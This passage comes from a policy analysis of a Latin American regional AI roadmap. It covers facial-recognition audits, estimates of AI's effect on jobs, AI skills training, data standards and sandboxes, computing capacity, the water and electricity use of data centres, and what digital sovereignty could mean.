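Evidence on the software itself is also easy to misread. Miguel cites an MIT study with error rates of up to 34.7% for Black women and under 1% for white men. In that 2018 study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well programs guessed a person's sex from a photograph, which is a different task from finding a face on a list. The public defender's report cites error rates 10 to 100 times higher for some groups. The US standards agency NIST found differences that large in false matches in 2019, but the size varied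 greatly among the 189 algorithms it tested, and some of the most accurate showed little difference. Brazilians therefore need test results for the products their police use.

#### What an audit would have to measure

An auditor would need to follow every alert to its outcome, because alerts that don't lead to an arrest can have very different implications. In Espírito Santo, facial recognition produced 104 alerts in 2026 and helped police arrest 40 people wanted in other states, according to *Reconhecimento facial já ajudou a prender 40 foragidos de outros estados* (Coutinho, 2026). The other 64 alerts could have been false matches, people who left before officers arrived, or repeated sightings of the same person.

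| Stage | What to measure |
|---|---|
| List | Share of warrants that are out of date; race and sex of the people listed |
| Cameras | Number of faces scanned in each area, and who lives there |
| Matching | False alerts per 100,000 faces and wanted people missed, for each group |
| Stop | Outcome of every alert, including stops that end in the street; time held and force used |
| Aftermath | Complaints, compensation, and how quickly police correct the list |

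Auditors can measure false matches by asking volunteers of known identity to walk past the cameras. Britain's National Physical Laboratory did this for two police forces in 2023. It found no significant racial difference at the match threshold it recommended, but at lower thresholds the software wrongly flagged Black people more often. Auditors must therefore test at the threshold the police use, and test again if the police change it.

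Some critics would rather ban the technology, because even an accurate system lets the state follow people through a city. *Resolução 17* (2025), from Brazil's National Human Rights Council (CNDH), cites a European Parliament committee's call for a ban in public places. An audit would show how much wrongful detention comes with the arrests and who suffers it, but it can't settle whether to ban the technology.

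### How many jobs AI may change

The first roadmap cited a 2020 OECD estimate that automation could replace more than 25% of jobs in the region, compared with an average of 14% in OECD countries. The 14% comes from a 2018 study by Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini. They combined a survey of workers' tasks with earlier expert judgements of what computers could take over, and counted jobs with a probability of automation above 70%. The study predates generative AI and covers all kinds of machines, including factory robots. It also measures what is technically possible, whether or not employers would find it worth paying for.

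Pawel Gmyrek, Hernan Winkler and Santiago Garganta produced a newer estimate for the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the World Bank in 2024. They used scores from GPT-4, an AI model, for how well generative AI could do each task in an occupation, and applied them to household surveys from the region. They counted a job as open to automation if AI could do nearly all its tasks, and as one where AI could raise productivity if AI could do some tasks but a person still had to do the rest.

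| Effect of generative AI | Share of jobs in the region |
|---|---|
| Any exposure | 26–38% |
| Could become more productive | 8–14% |
| At risk of full automation | 2–5% |

The outcome for the rest of the exposed jobs is uncertain. The older figure of 25% looks like the top line but is most comparable to the bottom one. The two studies cover different technologies, so comparing them doesn't show that the danger has fallen.

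In the newer estimate, exposed jobs are more often urban, formal and well paid, so the informal workers whom Burbano worries about are less likely to lose their jobs directly to generative AI. They are more likely to miss its benefits. Poor access to digital technology holds back about 17 million jobs, almost half of those that could become more productive. Women are more exposed to automation than men, partly because many do clerical work. In a 2025 global update, the ILO put 4.7% of women's jobs and 2.4% of men's in its most exposed category.

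Miguel Benítez-Rueda and Eric Parrado of the Inter-American Development Bank also used an AI model to score occupations, and estimated in 2024 that AI could affect 16 million jobs in Mexico within a year and 26 million within ten. Mexico's unemployment rate stayed around 3% through 2025, so these figures shouldn't be read as estimates of jobs eliminated.

All three estimates may now be too low, because current models can carry out much longer tasks on their own than GPT-4, which dates from 2023. But employers adopt technology slowly and unevenly, so job losses by June 2027 could still be small.

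### Junior jobs in technology

Luciana Benotti told SciDev.Net that AI is making it harder for technology graduates to find junior jobs, while employers expect more output from experienced staff. Benotti calls this a human rights issue that needs regional coordination.

Data from the United States support the first part. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied payroll records covering millions of workers. They found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers had held up. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger similarly found that junior employment fell in firms that adopted generative AI relative to other firms, mostly because of reduced hiring rather than more dismissals. In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, an AI company, reported no systematic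 rise in unemployment among workers highly exposed to AI, but some signs of slower hiring of young people.

The cause of the decline is less certain. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the decline when they compared workers within the same firms, which weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records and found almost no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours up to 2024, even though many of the workers used them.

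Benotti is therefore probably right about a decline in junior hiring in the United States, and AI is a plausible part of the cause. The effect in Latin America could be larger or smaller. Many of the region's developers work for foreign companies, so cuts abroad would affect them, but companies trying to save money may also move work to them. Brazil could check for a similar decline using Novo Caged, its monthly register of formal hiring, which records age and occupation. Governments would need surveys of hours and workloads to test the claim about pressure on experienced workers, because payroll data can't be used for that.

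### AI literacy and advanced skills

The free course on AI skills that SciDev.Net lists among the roadmap's actions would not do much for these graduates, because it is introductory and the region is already strongest in AI literacy. The region's ILIA score for AI literacy is nearly twice its score for professional training and four times its score for advanced talent. Eleven of the 19 countries in the index have no doctoral programme in AI.

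Thirteen of the 19 countries still don't include early AI skills in school curricula. Benotti warns that schools and media that adopt AI carelessly can make thinking more uniform and erase regional historical memory. People therefore need to learn when to doubt an AI system as well as how to use one.

The Working Group can leave much of the training in schools to UNESCO's regional observatory on AI in education. UNESCO launched it in April 2026 to bring together 33 education ministries, with CAF, CENIA and ECLAC among its partners, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches regional observatory on AI in education* (2026). The observatory is also meant to use Latam-GPT, an open language model for the region. The roadmap's course could then concentrate on adults, especially officials and workers whose jobs are changing.

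### Whether courses match the harms

Courses and guides alone are far too small a response, because a few hundred trained officials can't protect tens of millions of people from wrongful stops, especially when an outdated warrant database causes them. Regulators with binding powers can halt a practice directly, which training can't do. In August 2026 Brazil's data protection agency suspended the use of facial recognition to take attendance in Paraná's schools, as reported in Jornal de Brasília's *Agência suspende uso de reconhecimento facial para chamadas escolares no Paraná* (2026). The agency found that the law had no adequate rule for handling such sensitive data.

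The mismatch is similar for jobs. Training can raise earnings, but the good evidence for this comes from programmes much more intensive than an open course. In Colombia, Orazio Attanasio, Adriana Kugler and Costas Meghir studied a programme for poor young people that combined three months of classes with three months of work experience. Women who received a place earned almost 20% more than those who didn't. David Card and colleagues evaluated a comparable programme in the Dominican Republic and found no significant effect on employment and at most a modest one on wages. Even expensive training can have little effect, and it can't create junior jobs that employers no longer offer.

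Courses are still a reasonable place to start because they are cheap, need no new law and can reach countries with few specialists. Regulators also need trained staff, since an official who doesn't know what a false match rate is can't demand one in a contract. Governments that would reject a binding rule on police technology may accept a course, and its graduates may later ask for the rule. The danger is that governments treat the course as the whole response. International cooperation scored highest of 19 areas worldwide in the Global Index on Responsible AI (Mendes, 2024, in *Inteligencia artificial, derechos humanos y justicia social*). In Latin America, universities and civil society were more active than governments on bias, gender equity and labour protection.

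The Working Group could make training more useful by giving priority to people who buy, approve or supervise AI systems. Dominican officials who have to register systems by May 2027 are obvious candidates. The group could also revive the first roadmap's study of racism in public security and have a university carry it out. The study could start in São Paulo, where Smart Sampa already records why police released people. Researchers could ask the city for the race of those 211 people and the location of the cameras that flagged them.

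## Building computing and data capacity at an acceptable environmental cost

Trained people can do little with AI without data and computers. Under the 2026–2027 roadmap, governments promised a regional standard for data infrastructure, along with studies and workshops on technological infrastructure and data sandboxes. None of these would fund a data centre or a computer, but they could help governments decide what to build, share or rent, and how much electricity and water to use.

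### What a data standard must specify

The OECD summary names the standard but does not define its scope. "Data infrastructure" could mean the buildings and machines that hold data, or the rules that let different systems exchange it. The second meaning is more likely, because the most similar product of the first roadmap was about governing data for training algorithms.

Suppose two neighbouring countries want to train a model to predict dengue outbreaks. Each has a file of cases from the same week in April, and a program combines them:

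| Field | Country A's file | Country B's file | What a standard could require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 03/04/2026 (day first) | 04/03/2026 (month first) | 2026-04-03 |
| Place | "San José" | 0501 | A code from a shared list, starting with the country |
| Cases | 120, confirmed by a laboratory | 300, suspected by a doctor | Separate columns for suspected and confirmed cases |
| Permission | None stated | Research only | A licence that software can read |

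Without a standard, the program would count 420 cases and might assign some to March. If laboratories later confirm 40% of Country B's suspected cases, the confirmed total for both countries is 240, so the program's count would be 75% too high even though neither file contains an error.

International standards already exist for dates, codes and health records, so the drafters mostly have to choose among them. Agreeing on definitions is harder, since a ministry may have to change a form that its clinics have used for decades. The standard also has to cover how the data were collected, what is missing from them, and how another country's system can request them securely. A free checking tool would help as much as the standard's text. Officials could upload a file to see which rules it breaks, so countries wouldn't each interpret the standard in their own way.

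Getting permission to use data may take the most time. CENIA leads the development of Latam-GPT, the region's open language model. *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team went "door to door" asking for data and signed agreements with more than 40 institutions and individuals in 12 countries. These partners supplied about 200 billion tokens, the fragments of words that a model learns from, but this was only about 4% of the 4.5 trillion tokens the team had gathered. The team also drew on the web and collaborative sources.

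TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026) reports that many developers in the region risk lawsuits because countries lack specific rules on text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Latam-GPT's agreements avoided that risk but limited the model's scale. A standard licence would let a library give permission once, on known terms, instead of negotiating with each developer. The licence couldn't override copyright or data protection law, which only legislatures can change.

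Data that is easier to combine is also easier to misuse, for example if a government links welfare records to police files. The first version of the standard should therefore leave out personal data and cover subjects such as river levels, school locations and weekly disease totals. Even then, ministries might not publish anything. ILIA found in 2025 that the region produces plenty of data but much of it is unavailable for building AI. Ecuador, Guatemala, Peru and Paraguay had improved, however.

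### How a data sandbox works

A data sandbox lets a team test a use of data that would be too risky, or legally too uncertain, to try on the public. A sandbox can be technical, regulatory or both. In a technical sandbox, the team works on a secure computer system, often with artificial or anonymised records, and can't copy the data out. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator supervises the trial, gives legal advice and sometimes relaxes a rule for a fixed period.

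Suppose a health ministry wants to predict which patients will miss appointments, so that staff can phone them:

1. The ministry writes down the purpose, the data it needs, an end date and the results that would stop the trial.
2. The data protection authority reviews the plan and sets conditions.
3. Hospitals load as few records as possible into a secure system, without names.
4. The team trains and tests the model there. A reviewer checks every result before it leaves the system, because a table with one patient from a small village can identify that patient.
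5. The ministry deletes the data, publishes what it learned and decides whether to seek normal approval.

The workshop organisers could draw on earlier work in the region. Colombia's data protection authority set up a sandbox for privacy in AI projects in 2021, and CAF supported Brazil's data protection agency when it consulted the public on an AI sandbox in 2023. Good evidence on results is scarcer. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues studied the United Kingdom's sandbox for financial technology and found that companies raised about 15% more capital after joining. This benefited the companies, but it doesn't show that their customers were any safer.

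Critics worry that companies will use sandboxes to escape rules. Governments can reduce this risk by refusing to waive the rights of people whose data is used in the trials, and by publishing failed trials as well as successful ones. Each workshop should end with a draft agreement that a regulator can use, because a workshop alone does not provide a place to test systems. In the Dominican Republic, a sandbox could produce the test results that the supervisory body needs before it approves a high-impact system.

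### Computing, money and talent

The best regional figures come from ILIA, whose 2026 edition came out in October and covers 20 countries. The table combines the 2026 results, as reported by TeleSemana and Canal-AR's *ILIA 2026* (2026), with details from the 2025 edition. A GPU is a chip well suited to AI, and a teraflop is a trillion calculations per second.

| Measure | Result | Edition |
|---|---|---|
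| Brazil's share of the region's processing capacity | 92% | 2026 |
| Brazil's share of the region's GPUs | 87.7% | 2026 |
| GPUs per million people in Germany, Spain, Estonia, Portugal and Singapore | On average, about 29 times as many as in the region | 2026 |
| High-performance computing in Brazil, Argentina and Mexico | 121,000, 8,582 and 7,235 teraflops | 2025 |
| Region's share of global AI investment | 1.12%, compared with 6.6% of global GDP | 2025 |
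| Countries with a doctoral programme in AI | 14 of 20 | 2026 |
| Countries with a budget for their AI strategy | Brazil and Colombia | 2026 |

Some of the computing figures are inconsistent. Soto and colleagues put Brazil's share at over 90% in 2025, but Brazil has only 88% of the total for the three countries in the table, and including more countries could only lower that share. They also found GPUs more evenly spread per person, with good results for Uruguay, Costa Rica and Colombia. The 2026 figures suggest a much less even spread across the region as a whole. Brazil has about a third of the population of the 20 countries but 87.7% of the GPUs, which is roughly 14 times as many per person as the other 19 combined. Brazil has most of the capacity, but its exact share depends on the method.

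A country may have a lot of computing capacity that researchers can't use. Petrobras, Brazil's state oil company, owns several of the country's most powerful supercomputers and uses them largely to look for oil and gas. A study of regional capacity should therefore measure the hours available to outside users as well as computing power in teraflops.

Commercial data centres are less concentrated. Brazil has 49% of the Latin American market by capacity, according to *Brasil domina 49% do mercado de data centers na América Latina* (Sestrem, 2026). These centres also store files and run ordinary business software, so this figure and the 92% measure different things.

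The region may already have enough computing capacity for everyday use of AI. At the launch of the 2026 index, Raúl Katz, a former research director at a Columbia University institute, said the region's infrastructure could handle the expected demand for running AI models until about the end of the decade, according to TeleSemana. If Katz is right, the main shortage is of computing for research and for training new models, which takes far more capacity at once.

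Most of the new money for data centres is private. In 2025, Soto and colleagues counted nearly $200 million in public investment and more than $8 billion in private announcements for the following decade. Companies can cancel or shrink announced projects, but with private plans 40 times larger than public investment, they will still make most of the decisions about where to build. About 85% of the countries in the 2026 index have a national AI strategy, but only two have a budget for it.

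Talent seems to be improving faster. The number of countries with AI doctorates rose from eight to 14 between one edition of the index and the next, although one of the 14 may be newly included and the counting method may have changed. Canal-AR reported that Argentina was losing professionals with AI skills in 2022 but had a neutral balance by 2025. Talent matters for computing because a supercomputer needs engineers to run it and researchers to use it.

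### What the IDB has already studied

The roadmap's infrastructure studies could easily duplicate a study the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) published in May 2026. *Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence in Latin America and the Caribbean* (Farca, Jalife and colleagues, 2026) covers the infrastructure for storing, processing and moving data, from cloud services to supercomputers and internet exchange points. It also examines financing, staff, environmental impact and security, and describes uses of AI in the region's public sector. It includes two networks that matter for any shared project: RedCLARA, which connects the region's universities and research centres, and SCALAC, the advanced computing network.

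The study starts from the view that governments must invest in this infrastructure, for reasons that include growth, national security and long-term savings. This view is natural for a development bank, but it makes the study more useful for planning an investment than for deciding whether to make one. Alberto Farca and Salma Jalife worked on both the study and the 2025 edition of ILIA, so agreement between the two publications is not fully independent confirmation.

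The Working Group should commission only studies that do not already exist. The most useful would compare the costs of real projects, such as training a weather model or running a tax agency's chatbot, on a shared machine, a national one and a rented one. Public comparisons of this kind are hard to find for the region.

### Sharing, building or renting computers

The cost of owning computers, per hour of use, depends mostly on how busy they are. In a hypothetical example, a GPU costs $40,000, including its share of the building and network, plus $8,000 a year for electricity and staff, for a total of $80,000 over five years. A cloud company rents out the same chip for $3 an hour.

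| Share of the time in use | Cost per hour of use if owned | Cost per hour if rented |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $6.09 | $3.00 |
| 60% | $3.04 | $3.00 |
| 90% | $2.03 | $3.00 |

Owning becomes cheaper at about 61%. A country with a few dozen AI researchers may never reach that level alone, but ten countries sharing a machine probably could. These prices are invented and real ones change quickly, so a government should repeat the calculation with current quotes.

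Cost isn't the only consideration:

| Option | Cost | Control | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared regional supercomputer | High, but members divide it and can keep the machine busy | Members share it under agreed rules and the host country's law | Slow, because governments must first agree on a site and funding |
| National centre | High for one country, and wasteful if the machine is often idle | Strongest, although the chips still come from abroad | Usually two years or more |
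| Rented foreign cloud | Low at first, but high for constant heavy use | Weakest, because it depends on a contract and foreign law | Days or weeks |

Europe has tested the shared model. LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, cost about €202 million. The European Union paid half, and Finland and a group of other countries paid the rest in return for time on the machine in proportion to their contributions. LUMI opened in 2022, three years after its site was chosen. Latin America has no common budget like the EU's, so its governments would have to cover the EU's half themselves or borrow it from a bank such as CAF. If they divided time strictly by contribution, the smallest Caribbean states would get almost none. They could avoid this by reserving perhaps a tenth of the hours for countries without a machine of their own.

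A large country can build computing capacity on its own. In November 2025 Mexico announced Coatlicue, a public supercomputer of 314,000 teraflops that would cost about 6 billion pesos and take two years to build. If completed as planned, it would have more than 40 times the capacity that ILIA recorded for Mexico that year, and more than twice Brazil's. National projects can also stall for political reasons. In June 2026 the chip company Nvidia warned that a delayed tax incentive for Brazilian data centres was driving investment to neighbouring countries, according to *Brazil Is Losing the AI Data Center Race* (Williams, 2026). Nvidia has an interest in the incentive because it sells the chips these centres need.

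Renting computing capacity is the quickest option and can be the safest in a disaster. Soto and colleagues include a case in which Amazon's cloud service kept the justice system running in the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul after catastrophic floods. Amazon and Google both supported the index, so it isn't a neutral guide to cloud services, but a ministry that keeps all its files in one building does risk losing them in a single disaster.

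The drawback is dependence on a provider that can raise prices or withdraw a service. A fall in the local currency also makes a bill in dollars more expensive. Under a 2018 US law, American authorities can order American companies to hand over data even if they store it abroad. US sanctions also restrict what American cloud companies can offer in Cuba, which took part in the Montevideo summit, so a regional plan based entirely on American clouds would leave out at least one government.

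Governments could pool hours on existing machines, since nobody can build a regional supercomputer before the roadmap's 12 months end. SCALAC could choose among projects, and RedCLARA could carry the data. Governments could also negotiate a joint cloud contract, which would give small countries better prices. Both steps would show how much demand there is. If researchers from ten countries use all the pooled hours within a year, governments will have a good case for a shared machine.

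### Electricity and water

A data centre needs electricity for its computers and more for cooling them. Engineers measure the overhead by dividing the centre's total electricity use by the amount its computers use, so a result of 1.0 would mean no overhead. According to Soto and colleagues, Meta's centres in Sweden and Denmark come close to 1.1 with the help of cold Nordic air, a result that a centre in Panama could hardly match.

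Many centres save electricity by evaporating water to carry the heat away. Suppose a centre's computers draw 20 megawatts all year:

| Cooling method | Overhead ratio | Electricity per year | Water evaporated per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaporating water | 1.3 | 228 gigawatt-hours | 315 million litres |
| Air | 1.5 | 263 gigawatt-hours | Almost none |

In this hypothetical case, air cooling saves 315 million litres of water but uses an extra 35 gigawatt-hours, enough to supply about 17,500 homes for a year at 2,000 kilowatt-hours each. Air cooling would make sense in a dry place with plenty of solar power but could be the worse choice in a rainy country with an overloaded grid.

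Measurements of data centres' resource use are scarce. Google publishes the yearly water use of its own centres, including one in Quilicura, near Santiago, but many operators publish no figures for individual sites. Public debate in the region therefore relies heavily on permit applications, which contain planned or maximum amounts. Forecasts of electricity use also differ. Soto and colleagues write that data centres use about 1% of the world's electricity and could reach 8% by 2030 without efficiency measures. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that their share was about 1.5% in 2024 and would be just under 3% in 2030. The higher forecast looks implausible, although a few large centres can still strain a local grid.

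#### Google in Chile and Uruguay

Two disputes about Google data centres show why the figures matter. In 2020 Chilean authorities approved a centre in Cerrillos, part of Santiago, with a planned water use of up to 169 litres per second, or 14.6 million litres a day. The city had suffered a decade of drought, and residents campaigned against the centre. In February 2024 an environmental court partly reversed the approval because the assessment hadn't properly considered how climate change would affect the groundwater. Later that year Google said it would restart the application with an air-cooled design.

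In Uruguay, the dispute began when the environment ministry kept confidential how much water Google's planned data centre in Canelones, near Montevideo, would use. Daniel Pena, a researcher at the University of the Republic, went to court and learned in 2023 that the centre would use 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day, about as much as 55,000 people use at home. Montevideo was running out of fresh water that year, and its tap water was salty. Google then changed its plan to a smaller, air-cooled centre, which the government approved in 2024.

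Nationally, farms use far more water than data centres, and the centres bring investment and tax revenue, as supporters of the projects can point out. But this doesn't help a district whose wells are running low. In both cases, public pressure led to a design that used much less water, so the projects didn't need as much as first planned. The companies and governments could have avoided years of delay by publishing the water figures and comparing cooling methods before choosing a site.

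#### Certificates and disclosure

Only one in five data centres in the region meets international sustainability standards, according to ILIA. Certificates are also a weak substitute for measurements. ISO 50001, a common standard, certifies that a company has a system for managing its energy use, but the company can still use a very large amount of energy. Ecuador has the highest share of sustainable centres in the index, at 61.5%, but in 2024 a drought left the country so short of hydroelectric power that the government cut electricity for up to 14 hours a day. Even a certified centre would have competed with homes and hospitals for power during that shortage.

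Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Panama and the Dominican Republic include data processing in their official lists of green or sustainable activities, which can help companies get cheaper finance. These governments could grant that status only to companies that publish each site's yearly electricity use, its water use by month and source, and its diesel use for backup generators. Monthly water figures matter because a yearly total can hide heavy use in the dry season. Since 2024 the European Union has required larger data centres to report energy and water use, so many international operators already know how to collect such figures.

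The 2026–2027 roadmap has no confirmed environmental product, and a common reporting form would be inexpensive to add. It would also prevent companies from choosing the country that requires the least disclosure. Some governments may fear losing investment to neighbours that refuse to take part, which is a reason to agree on the form regionally.

### What digital sovereignty could mean

Federico Lecumberry is probably right that the Santo Domingo agreement lacks the word "sovereignty", but confirming this requires the full text. The word isn't in the OECD's summary, where the closest phrases are "equitable access to technology" and "robust, accessible, sustainable technological infrastructure". However, an analyst could have dropped it while shortening the text.

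The contrast with 2024 is smaller than it seems. The *Declaration of Montevideo* mentions digital sovereignty once, in its introductory paragraphs, and doesn't repeat the word in its resolutions. It also refers to the sovereignty "of our region", though sovereignty normally belongs to states. The Ibero-American alliance and eLAC2028 both use the word, so governments in the region haven't abandoned it.

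In practice, digital sovereignty could require very different things:

| | Modest requirement | Demanding requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The state can export its data in an open format and holds the encryption keys | All public data stay in the country |
| Models | Local staff can adapt and run an open model | Institutions in the region train their own models |
| Computing | A second provider or a backup centre is ready | The public owns the machines |
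| Skills | Officials can audit a system and replace it | Universities train enough specialists to build one |

To meet the modest requirements, a ministry must still be able to pay pensions on Monday if a foreign supplier stops its service on Friday. A government can do this with good contracts and a few capable engineers, and does not need a supercomputer.

Latam-GPT shows that developers can control a model without owning every machine they use. Its developers describe the project as a way to exercise digital sovereignty, though Amazon provided technical help and infrastructure for training. Because the model is open, institutions can run it on other computers. But the team would have had less freedom if Amazon had withdrawn halfway through training.

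Others use "sovereignty" more loosely. IDB's *Capturing the Data Center Opportunity in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025) lists stronger national digital sovereignty among the benefits of attracting data centres, along with jobs and tax revenue. A foreign company's centre is subject to local law, but the government doesn't decide who may use it or at what price. UNDP's report on its regional dialogue (2026) discusses sovereignty alongside "digital extractivism", a term critics use for foreign companies taking data and natural resources from a region and keeping most of the value. The bank and these critics could therefore disagree about whether the same data centre strengthens or weakens sovereignty.

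This ambiguity is the best reason to leave the word out. About 20 governments would have agreed to a term that some understand as open models and others as state control of the internet. The term could also suggest that every country must store its data at home, which would be expensive for small states and could break trade commitments. For example, the trade agreement between Mexico, the United States and Canada generally bars Mexico from requiring companies to keep their computing facilities in the country, although it treats government data separately. No country in the region can make the whole chain of AI technology itself, which is why the 2026 edition of ILIA recommends shared public goods.

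The Working Group would achieve more by writing the modest requirements into the data standard and a model cloud contract than by using the word "sovereignty". Governments that dislike the word could still accept a clause that lets them take their data elsewhere. Supporters of the term can answer that declarations contain many vague words, "ethics" among them, and that this one would give officials a reason to question a cheap contract that leaves them dependent on a supplier. Without it, "infrastructure" may come to mean little more than attracting foreign data centres. This is a fair concern, but including the word in the Montevideo text did not prevent that.
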